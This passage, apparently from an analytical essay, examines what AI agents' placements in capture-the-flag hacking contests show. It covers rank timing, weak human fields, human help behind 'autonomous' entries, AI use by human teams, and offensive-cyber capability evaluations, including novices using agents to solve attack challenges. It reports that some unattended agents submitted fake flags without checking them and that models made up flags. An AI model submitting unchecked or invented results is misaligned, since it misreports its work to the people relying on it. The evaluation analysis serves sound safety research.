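| AI vs. Humans | 163 teams | 3 hours | 6th | 21st (20th according to Petrov and Volkov) |
| Cyber Apocalypse | 8,129 teams | 3 hours | 22nd | 859th |
| Dragos OT | Over 1,200 teams | 24 hours | 1st | 6th |
| Pointer Overflow | 635 teams | 24 hours | 14th | 21st |
| Neurogrid | 155 AI teams | 48 hours | 1st | 1st |

The largest gap between early and final rank is at Cyber Apocalypse, where the developers switched CAI off after three hours. CAI was 22nd at that point and kept its points, but it fell to 859th over the following days as other teams kept scoring. The early rank overstates CAI's performance because many teams had probably done little by then, while the final rank understates it by comparing three hours of work with several days. A fairer test would compare CAI's score with each team's score after that team's first three hours of play.

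The paper's summary figures favour CAI's peak ranks over its final ones. The paper reports that CAI beat an average of 99.04% of teams, but this cannot be based on final ranks, because one of them, 859th of 8,129, is ahead of only about 89%. The final ranks and field sizes in the paper give an average of about 94%. That is still a strong record, though it includes the Neurogrid result, which involves no human teams.

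At Dragos, CAI's rank depended heavily on when it was measured. After two hours CAI had 2,900 points and the eventual winner had 7,300. CAI led at hours 7 and 8, but by hour 10 it was behind again, with 15,100 points to the winner's 15,900. The developers stopped it at hour 24, and it finished sixth.

CAI had lost the lead long before the stop, so stopping was probably not why it failed to win. It made its last solve at 20.3 hours, which left it with only two unsolved challenges. No team solved one of them, and only the top three teams solved the other, which CAI had tried without success, even with human help. With a second day, CAI might have solved that challenge and tied on points before deductions for hints.

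*Cybersecurity AI in OT* gives two explanations for why CAI stopped after 24 hours. In describing the method, it says the team set that limit to keep the experiment reproducible. In discussing limitations, it cites diminishing returns and says the remaining challenges were beyond the agent. If the time limit was the reason, the score may understate what CAI could do, but if the second explanation is right, CAI had largely finished.

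CAI probably placed sixth because of deductions for hints. The teams in fourth and fifth place had the same 18,900 points that the paper lists for CAI, but both reached that total later, so a tie-break on speed would have put CAI fourth. The paper's totals leave out deductions for hints, and the developers took every available hint when CAI attempted a challenge.

CAI finished first at Neurogrid, with 41 of 45 flags, but Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* confirms that human-only and AI-agent teams entered separately. *Cybersecurity AI* reports in its results section that CAI reached 10,517 points in 64 minutes, while 0ca needed more than 24 hours, but later attributes the slower time to "human teams" and concludes that CAI has a 20-fold speed advantage over them. The slower entrant was an AI agent, which 0ca had started on a free model to save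 money.

CAI joined the 64-day Pointer Overflow contest on day 51 and earned 11,500 of 16,000 points in 24 hours of operation. Beyond the ranks, the paper estimates that CAI would have reached the maximum score in about 48 hours of operation. CAI solved 44 challenges in its first 8.5 hours but only 14 in the remaining 15.5, a drop from about five an hour to fewer than one. At the slower rate, the roughly 21 challenges left would have taken about 23 more hours, which matches the estimate. But the estimate assumes that the rate would have stopped falling and that CAI could solve every remaining challenge. The paper acknowledges that CAI consistently failed to solve a few challenges, and CAI missed some even at Neurogrid, which it won.

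Alias Robotics has a commercial interest in how readers understand these results. That is a reason to check which results it emphasises, though it doesn't make the data wrong. Its *Case Studies* shows potential customers the temporary first place at Dragos alongside the final sixth place. A later paper, *Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence* (Mayoral-Vilches, Rass and colleagues, 2026), lists "#22 peak" for Cyber Apocalypse alongside final ranks from other contests but omits the 859th place.

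The company's own paper, *Cybersecurity AI*, nevertheless argues that success in contests doesn't establish general security ability. It says that Jeopardy contests now mainly reward automation and speed, and that agents built to capture flags may fail against unfamiliar targets or defenders who respond. This argument partly serves the company, since calling a contest obsolete because its product has mastered it is good advertising. But the argument applies to CAI's own placements as much as to anyone else's.

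### What speed can show

There is a serious case for measuring speed. *Cybersecurity AI in OT* argues from the defender's side that the first hours of analysis and containment can determine the outcome of an industrial incident. The same reasoning applies to attackers. If defenders need an hour to notice an intrusion and respond, an attacker who finishes in 40 minutes may succeed where an equally skilled one who needs three hours would fail, yet a ranking that ignored speed would treat them as equals.

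Choosing the right measure is difficult. The paper's main figure is that CAI reached 10,000 points 37% faster than the average of the top five human teams. One of those teams, hxteam, took more than 20 hours, which lowered the average speed. Without hxteam, CAI's advantage in points per hour falls to about 18%, and its lead over the fastest human team was about 3%, or ten minutes. Four of the five teams reached 5,000 points before CAI did. Hxteam was by far the slowest of the five to reach 10,000 points but finished second overall. CAI's use of hints may also have increased its speed, and the paper's scores leave out the penalty for using them.

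Points per hour also measure how much work a system gets through, not how quickly it completes one job. Twenty copies can attack 20 separate challenges at once, but they can't speed up an intrusion in the same way when each step depends on the one before. CAI's early tests on Hack The Box's practice platform support this distinction. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues found in spring 2025 that CAI beat the fastest human time on 15 of 18 standalone challenges, but on only one of the platform's "machines", targets that require several stages of attack. Later models may do better, but solving separate puzzles at a high rate does not by itself show that an agent can act faster than a defender.

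### What a report on a placement should disclose

A report of a competition result should start with the final rank, the number of teams and whether they were people, AIs or both. If it also gives a peak rank, it should state when the peak occurred and when the agent started and stopped. It should include the number of challenges solved and the scoring rules, including any points deducted for hints, so readers can tell whether an entrant was ahead because it solved more challenges, solved challenges that few others solved, or was only faster.

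The report should then give the number of attempts at each challenge, including failures, and the number of copies of the agent that ran at once. Without the attempt counts, readers can't distinguish an agent that usually succeeds from one that succeeded once in 30 tries. 0ca comes close by naming the models used, describing the six parallel machines and publishing records of the attempts, though a few are missing.

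Cost should mean what the team spent on the contest. *Cybersecurity AI* criticises Anthropic and Google DeepMind for leaving out costs, but its own headline figure, a drop from $5,940 to $119 per billion tokens (the units of text a model processes), is a projection. The calculation treats alias1 as practically free because Alias Robotics sells it by subscription with unlimited use. The figure doesn't show what CAI's first place at Neurogrid cost, or what an attacker would have to pay for the same performance.

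Write-ups need to describe human input specifically, because people use words like "autonomous" loosely. 0ca reports solving 38 of 45 flags "without any manual intervention", but also describes encouraging the agents to try new approaches when they gave up. 0ca also reports five solves from a more interactive phase, headed "Human-in-the-Loop". The write-up lists solves by phase, so a reader who wants a stricter definition of autonomy can exclude those five.

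## Who the human competitors are

The third premise in the argument that an AI's high placement shows it is dangerous is that the people it beat were skilled and trying to win. Open contests rarely screen entrants, so the human field (the human teams an AI competes against for rank) can include professionals, schoolchildren and people who registered but never returned. How impressive a rank looks depends partly on which of these teams the percentage includes.

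### Registered teams and scoring teams

Many teams that register for an open contest never solve anything. The table shows three placements with and without those teams. The figures for the first two contests come from Petrov and Volkov, and those for PicoCTF come from Anthropic.

| Contest (2025) | AI entrant and place | Teams registered | Teams with a solve | Rank among registered | Rank among teams with a solve |
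|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI vs. Humans | CAI, 20th | 403 | 158 | Top 5% | Top 13% |
| Cyber Apocalypse | CAI, 859th | 8,129 | 3,994 | Top 11% | Top 22% |
| PicoCTF | Claude, 297th | 10,460 | 6,533 | Top 3% | Top 5% |

More than half of the registered teams in each contest solved nothing (245 of 403 at AI vs. Humans and 4,135 of 8,129 at Cyber Apocalypse), so an AI could beat most of the field by solving one or two challenges. Palisade's React&Plan agent, which solved two at Cyber Apocalypse, finished ahead of about 61% of registered teams but only about 20% of those that solved at least one.

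Different organisations also use different totals for the same event. Hack The Box says AI vs. Humans had 403 human teams, but that total includes the AI entrants, and only about 150 human teams were active, according to the same article. Anthropic uses a total of 161. Claude's 30th place was in the top 7% of 403 teams, or the top 19% of 161.

A comparison with human teams should include those that worked for two days and failed but not those that never opened a challenge, so leaving out every team without a solve is not always fairer. Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025* reports that 1,337 human teams registered for the company's Neurogrid contest in November 2025, 958 attempted at least one challenge and 441 solved at least one. So 379 teams never tried, and 517 tried and failed, though some of those may have given up after a few minutes.

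### Casual entrants and absent experts

Even teams that solve at least one challenge vary widely in skill and effort. Cyber Apocalypse was free and open to everyone, with challenges from beginner to advanced level. According to Hack The Box's event page, *Cyber Apocalypse 2025*, anyone who signed up and completed one challenge got a subscription discount, and anyone who scored more than 200 points got a certificate of attendance. Most of the $95,000 in prizes was for the top ten teams. A beginner had no realistic chance of winning more than the discount and certificate, and could stop after earning them.

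PicoCTF draws university students and independent learners as well as the high-school students it is known for. CyLab Academy, which runs the contest, counted 4,338 middle- and high-school students among the 14,286 participants in 2026, or about 30%. Most participants each year are new to picoCTF. In 2021, 2023 and 2024, only 20% to 26% of active newcomers solved even one hard challenge. In 2026 nearly half did, and CyLab Academy considers AI help the most plausible reason. The same picoCTF rank therefore represents a different achievement from one year to the next.

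Strong players had reasons to skip AI vs. Humans. CTFtime, a website that ranks teams across contests, gave the event a rating weight of zero, so winning it would not have raised a team's ranking there. The listing also advertised challenges no harder than medium. Some experienced players entered anyway. One told Petrov and Volkov about playing on "a couple of internationally-ranked teams with years of experience". But nobody has published how many such players took part, or how many of the teams ranked below CAI had any professional experience.

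A lower percentile can be more impressive when the field is screened. Claude finished in the top 3% at PicoCTF and the top 22% at the Airbnb contest, but Airbnb had invited its teams from leading technology companies. Organisers can also encourage professionals to make a real effort. Hack The Box's *Global Cyber Skills Benchmark 2025* offered continuing-education credits to certified security professionals whose teams scored at least 15,000 points.

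Team size complicates the comparison further. Cyber Apocalypse allowed one to 20 players per team, and its 18,369 players averaged just over two per team. At AI vs. Humans, many of the top teams had five members, but a team of two came second. In *Neurogrid CTF: Human-Only 2025*, one player reports finishing in the top four while playing alone. Petrov and Volkov conclude that the best AI at Cyber Apocalypse outperformed 90% of humans, but their data compare it with teams. If larger teams tended to place higher, the percentage of players whose teams CAI beat was lower than the percentage of teams it beat.

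### The Neurogrid comparison

Neurogrid shows how the AI advantage changes against stronger human teams. Hack The Box set the same 36 challenges, across nine subject areas and four difficulty levels, in separate human-only and AI contests. Besides the 958 human teams, 120 AI-agent teams with human supervisors attempted at least one challenge.

For each challenge, Hack The Box divided the share of AI teams that solved it by the share of human teams that did, then averaged these ratios. It repeated the calculation for the highest-ranked teams on each side. It measured speed by comparing the median times of the AI and human teams that solved each challenge.

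| Teams compared | AI solve rate relative to human | AI speed relative to human |
|---|---|---|
| Whole field | 3.2 times | 1.4 times |
| Top 25% | 2.84 times | Not stated |
| Top 10% | 2.3 times | 2.9 times |
| Top 5% | 1.69 times | 4.1 times |

The headline figure of 3.2 depends on the averaging method. If 40% of AI teams and 20% of human teams solve one challenge, while 5% and 1% solve another, the ratios are 2 and 5, which average 3.5. Yet an AI team solves only about 2.1 times as many challenges as a human team on average. Averaging ratios gives a hard challenge with very few human solves as much weight as an easy one with hundreds. Hack The Box reports that, among teams with at least one solve, the solve rate was 27% for AI and 16% for humans, a ratio of 1.7. Combined with the number of teams that solved nothing, those rates imply that, across all active teams, an AI team solved about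 2.7 times as many challenges as a human team.

The narrowing at the top is probably real, but part of it comes from comparing solve rates as a ratio. If the best human teams solve 60% of the challenges, even a perfect AI's solve rate is only 1.67 times as high. Against weaker human teams, the ratio can be much larger. The top 5% of the 120 AI teams is also only six teams, compared with about 48 human teams, so one or two unusual AI entries could noticeably change the result.

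The AI advantage was 2.40 times on very easy challenges, peaked at 3.89 on medium ones and fell to 2.97 on hard ones. On average, 42.6% of AI teams and 19.1% of human teams solved a very easy challenge, while 20.1% and 5.9% solved an easy one. AI teams still solved hard challenges at about three times the human rate, although Hack The Box calls the drop after medium difficulty a ceiling on AI capability. The advantage also varied by subject, from 1.68 times in forensics to 5.15 in secure coding. It was above two in both coding and reverse engineering, where Hack The Box describes top teams as close to parity.

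Reports disagree about whether AI teams were faster than human teams across the whole field. According to Hack The Box's figures, AI teams were 43% faster, while Help Net Security, reporting on the same contest in March 2026, described them as marginally slower on average. Both report that AI was several times faster among the top teams, so that finding is better supported.

The best human team completed all 36 challenges and the best AI team 32. This is weaker evidence of human superiority than it looks, because the human winner was the best of 958 teams and the AI winner the best of only 120. If both groups had the same distribution of ability, the strongest team would still be human about 89% of the time. The three challenges that no AI team solved are stronger evidence. 0ca identifies them as two attacks on running programs and one problem about blockchain software. With 120 AI teams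 trying, bad luck probably doesn't explain all three failures, although similar models may have failed in similar ways.

Hack The Box calls Neurogrid the largest controlled comparison of its kind, but it did not randomly assign teams to the AI and human contests. The AI contest offered $50,000 in AI credits to the top three teams, and people able to build an agent for it may have known more about hacking than the average entrant in the human contest. Some of the AI teams' advantage may therefore come from the expertise of the people who entered.

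Hack The Box has a commercial interest in the finding that AI raises output but experts remain essential. Its home page, *Cyber Mastery*, advertises both training for security staff and a range for testing AI agents. Its Neurogrid briefing for corporate security executives recommends deploying AI and investing in people who can direct it. The counts of teams and solves are still useful, and more reliable than the staffing advice Hack The Box draws from them.

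### From solve times to a time horizon

A rank is a poor guide to how much human work an AI can replace. Petrov and Volkov tried to measure this with a time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes with a 50% success rate. They borrowed the method from METR, a research organisation that had applied it to software engineering.

They used the records from Cyber Apocalypse to measure how long each team took on each challenge, from first access, when it downloaded the files or started the target machine, to submitting the correct flag. For each challenge, they took the median time among the teams they counted as experts and noted whether AI had solved it, then fitted a curve to the results. The curve falls as human times get longer, because AI solved more of the quick challenges than the slow ones. The time horizon is the human time at which the curve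 crosses 50%. With the top 1% of human teams as the experts, it was 1.3 hours, or 78 minutes, as The Decoder reports.

Petrov and Volkov summarise the result as about one hour of effort from a median CTF participant. But the 78 minutes came from the median of the top 1%, about 80 teams, who are very different from typical participants. The horizon depends on which teams are used to measure it. If AI has an even chance at a challenge that the top teams solve in 1.3 hours and ordinary teams in three, its horizon is 1.3 hours by one standard and three by the other, though its ability is the same. A selection effect works in the opposite direction, because weaker teams record a time only if they succeed, and those that solve a hard challenge are unlikely to be typical. Petrov and Volkov recalculated the horizon with several definitions of an expert and found that it kept a similar order of magnitude,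 which supports a rough figure but still allows it to vary several-fold.

Recorded solve times are also an imperfect measure of human effort. A team that opens a challenge in the evening, sleeps and solves it after breakfast may record 12 hours for two hours of work, which makes the horizon too long. Five people sharing a challenge may finish in less time than one expert would need, and teams that gave up record no time at all, both of which make the horizon too short. The AI results probably also understate what the models could do, since CAI ran for only three hours and Palisade's own agents were not built to interact with remote machines.

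Another estimate from the same year was far lower. Peters (2025), in *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, applied METR's method to five sets of security tasks and found a horizon of six minutes for the best models available that summer. The tasks' "human-expert estimated times" ranged from half a second to 25 hours. In a later post, *Extending cyber task horizons*, Peters lists these time estimates and the single attempt models were allowed per task among the study's limitations. The two estimates also used different tasks and harnesses, so the gap between six minutes and 78 cannot be attributed only to how human time was measured.

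More recent studies have timed professionals directly. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a 2026 study by Lyptus Research, which worked with ten security experts and found a horizon of about three hours for two leading models of early 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and uses expert estimates for the rest. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, succeeded so often on the longest tasks that AISI could not tell where their performance would start to fall. When there was no limit on how much text the models could process, AISI could not calculate a horizon. The longest task would take a person about 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more.

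METR has a similar problem in software. Its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even the expanded set of tasks as nearly saturated. Palisade's estimate of about one hour therefore measures the agents of March 2025 and is a poor guide to what AI can do now.

### What a good human baseline needs

Researchers in other areas of AI testing have set standards for human baselines, which measure how well people do on the tasks given to an AI. Contests meet some of these standards better than many benchmarks do. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a proposed framework for comparing AI with people, calls for giving both the same tasks, instructions, response format and tools. A CTF gives every entrant the same challenges and deadline and checks every answer the same way. By contrast, *HumanVQA* (2026) found that only 49 of 101 reports on tests of how well AI understands images gave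 a human baseline, and just one of those 49 stated a time limit for the people tested.

Contests do worse on sampling. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* recommends a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper-secondary education. That suits a test of general cognitive ability, but most such adults would solve almost nothing in a hacking contest, so beating them would reveal little. The baseline should instead match the concern, using people who break into systems for a living if the worry is that AI could replace professional attackers, and novices if the worry is that AI could make them dangerous.

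Contest organisers could borrow from AISI, which grades its tasks from "technical non-expert", such as a data analyst who knows little about security, up to "expert". They could ask entrants about their experience at registration and publish an AI's rank within each experience group. They could also ask about team size and how many hours each team played.

A human baseline depends on participants' effort as well as their skill. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of whether AI could help with chemical or biological weapons, evaluators should report how much time participants had and what resources they could use. For full marks, they must also explain how they motivated participants and how long participants actually spent on a typical question. The reasoning is that poor elicitation can understate people's abilities, as it can a model's, and a low human baseline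 makes the model seem more dangerous than it is.

The evidence on payment suggests that this effect can be modest. In pilot tests for *ChatBench* (2025), a study of how people answer questions with and without AI, average accuracy in mathematics was higher when correct answers were rewarded in 19 of 27 comparisons. The improvement was small. But motivation probably matters more in a hacking contest, which can last for days, than in answering a mathematics question, which takes minutes. A casual team loses little by abandoning a hard challenge on the first evening. Agents give up too, but their operator can tell them to try again, as 0ca did at Neurogrid.

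A baseline also needs enough people. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for reporting AI tests, would have researchers justify their sample size and state the smallest difference they could detect. If five of ten experts solve a challenge, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate of similar experts runs from 19% to 81%. If 50 of 100 solve it, the interval narrows to about 40% to 60%. But a contest with 20 challenges is still a small sample of tasks, however many people take part.

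Open contests have many participants but little control over who they are, while studies with hired experts control who takes part but have few participants. Organisers could combine the two by recruiting a few dozen professionals of known experience for an open contest and paying them for each solve. The professionals would enter in teams of fixed size, use the same permitted tools as the AI, and record their working time even on challenges they abandoned. Organisers could then see where professionals rank in the open field. An AI in the top 11% would be close to professional level on those tasks if the professionals typically finished in the top 10%, but not if they typically finished in the top 2%.

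### Whether beating ordinary hackers is enough

Most real attackers are not elite either. A criminal who breaks into neglected systems does not need the skill to win DEF CON's hacking contest, so an AI that matches an average hacker could still do widespread harm. On this view, the weakness of teams in open competitions matters less, because the relevant threshold is median skill.

*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) supports this argument. In an earlier study at RAND, a research organisation, novices and more technical users had up to eight hours to attempt CTF challenges with the help of chatbots from August 2025. They almost never solved the harder ones, even though some had a background in security. The researchers later gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running models available in April 2026. It solved each one in under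 an hour, for less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and a person intervened only when a process got stuck.

AI is clearly better at these tasks than the ordinary user. Sperisen and colleagues infer that unskilled people may soon be able to exploit many unpatched systems, if they cannot already. An agent could make this possible without outperforming any expert.

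However, the median contestant does not represent the median attacker well. At AI vs. Humans and Cyber Apocalypse, the median registered team solved nothing, so beating it doesn't demonstrate a useful level of skill. Low-skilled attackers have often relied on malicious code written by more skilled programmers, so they could do more in practice than their own contest scores would have suggested. An AI that beats them at solving puzzles may therefore add less to what they can do than the comparison implies. It adds the most where no ready-made code exists, because Claude Code can write a working attack on demand.

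The relevant threshold also depends on the target. Average skill may be enough against an old server with a known flaw, but an intruder in a bank's network has to deal with people trying to stop the attack. Sperisen and colleagues themselves call for tests with active defenders. For the old server, a direct test would measure whether a novice with an agent can break in, and how much more often than a novice without one, because neither can be determined from an AI's percentile in an open contest.

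## Contests in which humans and AI work together

The fourth premise is that the AI did the work itself. People often help the entries they register as AI, and since late 2025 many human teams have handed part of their work to agents. A contest may therefore be ranking mixed teams of people and AI, even when its leaderboard labels some teams "AI" and others "human".

### Degrees of autonomy

An "AI team" can work in at least three ways. An unattended agent chooses every step, and people only set it up, watch it and switch it off. A steered agent does most of the work, but its operator restarts it with a hint, abandons a failing approach or carries out a step the agent can't manage. A human using an assistant decides what to try, asks the model for explanations or code, and often runs the commands.

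A flag doesn't show whether a person or an AI found it, so organisers need other evidence. *AI In Cybersecurity Education* (Xi, Shao and colleagues, 2026) describes how this evidence was collected at CSAW, a student-run security event where teams had ten days to solve 16 challenges with AI. Teams claiming an autonomous solve had to submit the agent's code and an unaltered log of its reasoning, commands and results, and could not edit prompts or type commands during the run. Teams using an assistant submitted their full conversations. Teams that combined the two submitted both records, showing where control passed between person and agent. A correct flag earned no credit if the steps leading to it were missing. These checks mattered because autonomous entries could earn up to 25% in bonus credit, which gave teams a reason to exaggerate.

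The 17 teams that used only assistants solved an average of 2.7 challenges, the two with autonomous agents solved 5.5, and the three that combined methods solved 7.7. These groups are too small to rank the methods, and better engineers may have chosen to build agents. One assistant-only team solved eight challenges, more than either autonomous team.

News reports are usually less precise about human involvement. The New York Times' *AI and humans battle it out in a cybersecurity showdown* (2026) covers a college defence contest in which Anthropic's team of up to 32 agents finished seventh of 11, against teams of eight students. Anthropic employees gave the agents "little help", which could mean restarting a crashed program or advising which server to protect first. Two of the contest's human attackers also used agents, but gave them specific tasks and watched for serious mistakes.

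Players' accounts of how they use AI assistants may be unreliable. In *CTFs and AI* (2026), an organiser of the Ph0wn contest writes that players publicly say they never use AI, or use it only for side questions, while visitors see it on every screen. The organiser attributes this more to self-deception than to lying.

### Agents and assisted players on the same challenges

*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) compared unattended agents with people at a 24-hour university contest. With help from a security firm, the organisers wrote 17 new challenges worth 7,700 points in total. Of the 95 participants, 41 joined the study. Most were undergraduates, and 17 had never played in a capture-the-flag (CTF) contest. The researchers gave these 41 participants a chat assistant that ran three of Anthropic's models (Claude Sonnet 4.5,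 Opus 4.1 and Haiku 3.5), and they recorded 2,299 messages.

Before the contest, most participants expected to work with the AI through trial and error, and many expected to refine solutions with it. In practice, they most often pasted in the whole challenge and asked the AI to solve it. They rejected fewer than 1% of the commands it suggested and typically returned the output 23 seconds later. The person who wrote the challenges reviewed six of the conversation logs and thought users were little more than an interface between the AI and the computer.

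Users with more AI experience succeeded in 62% of their tasks, compared with 27% for those with less. The more experienced users more often worked through a challenge with the AI in logical steps. The strongest players also supplied observations, such as that a server seemed to be delaying its replies deliberately. Weaker players often resubmitted the same challenge in the same conversation, hoping for a better answer. Novice AI users received 91% of the model's refusals, including one for a bare request for a target's social security number.

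The researchers conclude that poor prompting often limited results more than the models' reasoning did. To test the models without the participants, they ran four agents with each of the three models on the same challenges. Each combination had up to three attempts per challenge, with a higher spending limit each time. The best was a commercial agent running Sonnet 4.5, which solved 12 challenges for 4,900 points. It ran for about four hours, used about $95 in model fees, and would have placed second on the human scoreboard. Claude Code with the same model would have come third. The commercial agent scored only 1,100 with Haiku 3.5, so a good agent could not make up for a weak model.

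The comparison does not isolate prompting, because the best agents could install tools and run commands directly, whereas people had to pass commands and results back and forth themselves. Second place is also the best result from 12 combinations, in a field of mostly students. The published solve rates imply 43 human teams. Many of their members had access to the same models, so the agent outscored AI-assisted students rather than unaided experts.

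Tang and colleagues then asked the commercial agent's developers to retry the five challenges it had failed, this time with a person watching and stepping in. They solved two more, raising the score to 5,700, which would have won the contest.

One of these challenges was a program that opened a window and asked for a password. The agent's computer had no display, so the program would not start, and the agent used up its budget trying to run it. In the second attempt, a person told the agent to study the code without running it, supplied a word list that a firewall had blocked, and suggested searching more of the code. The agent then found and reproduced the thousands of random numbers it needed to recover the flag.

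The developers knew which challenges had defeated their agent, so the score of 5,700 is not comparable with one earned during the contest. But the case shows that a little help can change a placement. The two extra solves added 800 points, the difference between second place and first. A log that recorded only the agent's commands would have made the password solve look autonomous.

### AI in the human field

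Hack The Box's 2026 Global Cyber Skills Benchmark was a five-day contest in May for company teams of up to 30 people. Hack The Box allowed AI as a "co-pilot" for tasks such as writing scripts and suggesting hypotheses, but prohibited autonomous and semi-autonomous solving. Even so, Hack The Box's *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team* reports that 54 teams had 93 designated agent accounts, 46 of which were active.

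Agent accounts were most common near the top. They appeared in 17 of the top 25 teams (68%) and 16 of the next 75 (21%). Hack The Box warns that this association does not prove that agents improved performance. Good teams may adopt new tools sooner, and larger teams may be more likely both to place well and to include someone who can set up an agent.

The agent accounts submitted 4.2% of all flags and earned 4.6% of the points. AI's real contribution was probably larger, because players could get a solution from an agent and submit it from their own accounts, and the rule against autonomous solving gave them a reason to do so. But the figures could also overstate AI's contribution, since a person may have done most of the work behind a flag that an agent account submitted.

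Banning AI does not guarantee that teams compete without it. The organisers of RITSEC's 2026 contest prohibited players from giving a language model any challenge files, and sylvie.fyi describes how they enforced the ban. They set some challenges that a competent person would need 20 to 30 minutes to solve but a model could solve almost instantly, then asked suspiciously fast teams to explain their work. They also looked for flags that a model had made up. They disqualified just over 100 of about 800 teams, including 28 of the 36 that ranked in CTFtime's top 50.

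The organisers checked mainly the top of the leaderboard, so these figures do not show how common AI use was further down. The organisers may also have missed teams that hid their AI use well. About 20 teams appealed and only one succeeded, which suggests that few teams were wrongly disqualified, although the same organisers judged the appeals.

Two of the banned teams appeared to be run by staff of the AI developers Anthropic and Z.ai. Someone at Anthropic acknowledged the complaint and said the company was adding safeguards to prevent a repeat. Without the ban, these teams would have counted as human competitors in any other AI entrant's ranking.

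### Compressed scoreboards

CyLab Academy's records for picoCTF show a sharp change in 2026. The table's middle column covers teams that placed between 6th and 50th.

| Year | Hard challenges solved by 6th to 50th | Points between 1st and 50th |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 71% | 5,150 |
| 2022 | 92% | 1,000 |
| 2023 | 79% | 1,800 |
| 2024 | 88% | 1,500 |
| 2025 | 81% | 1,500 |
| 2026 | 100% | 0 |

The challenges differ from year to year, so the gaps are only roughly comparable. Still, the gap did not narrow between 2024 and 2025, and then disappeared. The median time for the first team to solve a hard challenge fell from about 40 minutes in 2025 to five minutes in 2026. Across the whole field, the share of hard challenges solved rose from 5–7% to more than 18%.

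CyLab Academy considers three explanations for the change other than AI. It rules out easier challenges because it judges that their difficulty had not changed. It rules out leaked answers because leaks usually cause a late burst of solves among weaker teams, whereas the 2026 solves began immediately. It also considers stronger entrants an unlikely explanation, because returning players improved their percentile less often than before. This argument is weak, since an influx of strong newcomers would itself push returning players down the rankings. AI remains the best explanation for such a sudden change, but the platform did not record who used it.

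There were also direct signs that some agents ran unattended. Some participants told CyLab that their agents had found fake flags in online repositories and submitted them without checking. These participants contested their disqualification or asked CyLab to get the repositories taken down.

In Hack The Box's annual benchmark, the median solve came 1,564 minutes after the start in 2024, 978 minutes in 2025 and 827 minutes in 2026. About 80% of that drop occurred by the 2025 contest, before the more capable agents of late 2025 appeared. Hack The Box regards AI as a leading cause but also credits better preparation, reusable tools and familiarity with the platform.

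*The Death of the CTF* (2026) covers a longer period, using data on 423 practice machines that Hack The Box released between 2017 and 2025. The time until the first player took full control of a machine fell by about 16% a year, with the sharpest drops after language models appeared. These times measure only the fastest player on each machine, so they are weak evidence about the rest of the field.

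The security firm OtterSec reported in July 2026 that the gap between the best teams and the rest of the top ten had been shrinking in every tier of contest. It argues that a Jeopardy leaderboard increasingly measures how much model use a team can afford. OtterSec is also releasing contest software with finer-grained scoring, so it has some interest in persuading organisers that the old format has failed.

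### The dispute over what open contests measure

*The CTF scene is dead* (2026) argues that open scoreboards no longer measure human skill cleanly. Its author played for an international team that regularly finished in the top ten until the end of 2025. The author writes that earlier models could solve many medium challenges from a single prompt, but hard challenges still decided contests. After Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, agents could solve almost every medium challenge and some hard ones. A team could automatically start one agent per challenge, wait an hour, and then have its members work on whatever was left. Teams that refused were, in the author's words, "playing a slower version of the competition".

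Several organisers say that competition pushes teams towards using AI agents. LakeCTF complains in *The no-LLM policy* that the most competitive strategy is now to improve one's agents instead of learning a subject. UMassCTF (2026) reports that teams who dislike agents feel forced to use them to keep up.

The usual reply is that the hardest challenges still separate teams, which fits 유's report that the AI placed 18th at Codegate 2026. Some contests also use steeper scoring to give these challenges more weight. *The CTF scene is dead* accepts that AI cannot solve everything at DEF CON, but objects that elite finals have few participants and that teams must first pass easier qualifiers. If agents do well in the qualifiers, some of the people best able to solve the hardest problems may never reach the final.

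The two sides are mostly describing different levels of competition. Hard finals can still show which teams solve problems that agents cannot, but a place in the middle of an open leaderboard now reveals little about a team's skill without AI. An AI's placement is therefore more informative in a hard final, provided its rivals' use of AI is known.

Others reply that using AI well is itself a skill. *CTFs and AI* describes a survey of Ph0wn players in which, on every challenge, some teams found AI helpful and others did not. For one set of challenges, one team reported a fully automatic solve while three said AI had not helped at all. Fewer than 30% of respondents had a paid AI account, so spending alone probably did not decide the results there. The organiser thinks nearly every team at the more competitive Insomni'hack had one. The difference between experienced and novice AI users in Tang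 and colleagues' study also supports the view that skill matters. But *The CTF scene is dead* argues that contests are a poor test even of AI skill, because most of the necessary software is freely available or easy to generate.

Some organisers are trying to preserve a way to compare AI with humans. KalmarCTF let teams declare low AI use and appear on a separate scoreboard, which carried no prizes and so gave them little reason to lie. UMassCTF created an "Old Fashioned" division for teams that do not use autonomous agents. LakeCTF banned language models, though its organisers acknowledged that they could not fully enforce the ban and would rely on trust. Its final, hosted by the Swiss university EPFL, brought ten teams together in person (EPFL, 2026), where organisers can supervise players more easily than online.

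### The same rank in 2024 and 2026

These changes make rank alone a misleading measure of AI progress. At picoCTF, the 50th-placed team finished 1,500 points behind the winner in 2024 but tied with the winner on points in 2026. An AI that came 50th in both years would have improved considerably without its rank changing.

An agent can improve and still drop in rank as its rivals adopt AI. If those rivals use the same model as the agent, it may finish ahead of them because it has a better harness, a larger budget or a more skilful operator. A ranking of "better than 95% of human teams" mainly compared an agent with people in 2024, but by 2026 it could largely be a comparison with other AI systems and the people directing them.

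Organisers could make results from different years more comparable by entering the same agent every time, with the same model, tools and spending limit. If that agent fell from 50th to 400th while solving a similar share of comparable challenges, the other entrants would have become stronger. A model with downloadable weights would work well because its developer could not withdraw it between contests. A supervised group of players working without AI would provide a second baseline and show how much a newer agent's performance had changed relative to people's.

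## Whether the tasks were new to the model

The fifth premise in the argument that a high-placing model is dangerous is that the model had not seen the tasks before. Players publish solutions to past challenges, called write-ups, and these can end up in training data. How much this contamination matters depends on exactly what the model had seen.

### Four kinds of exposure

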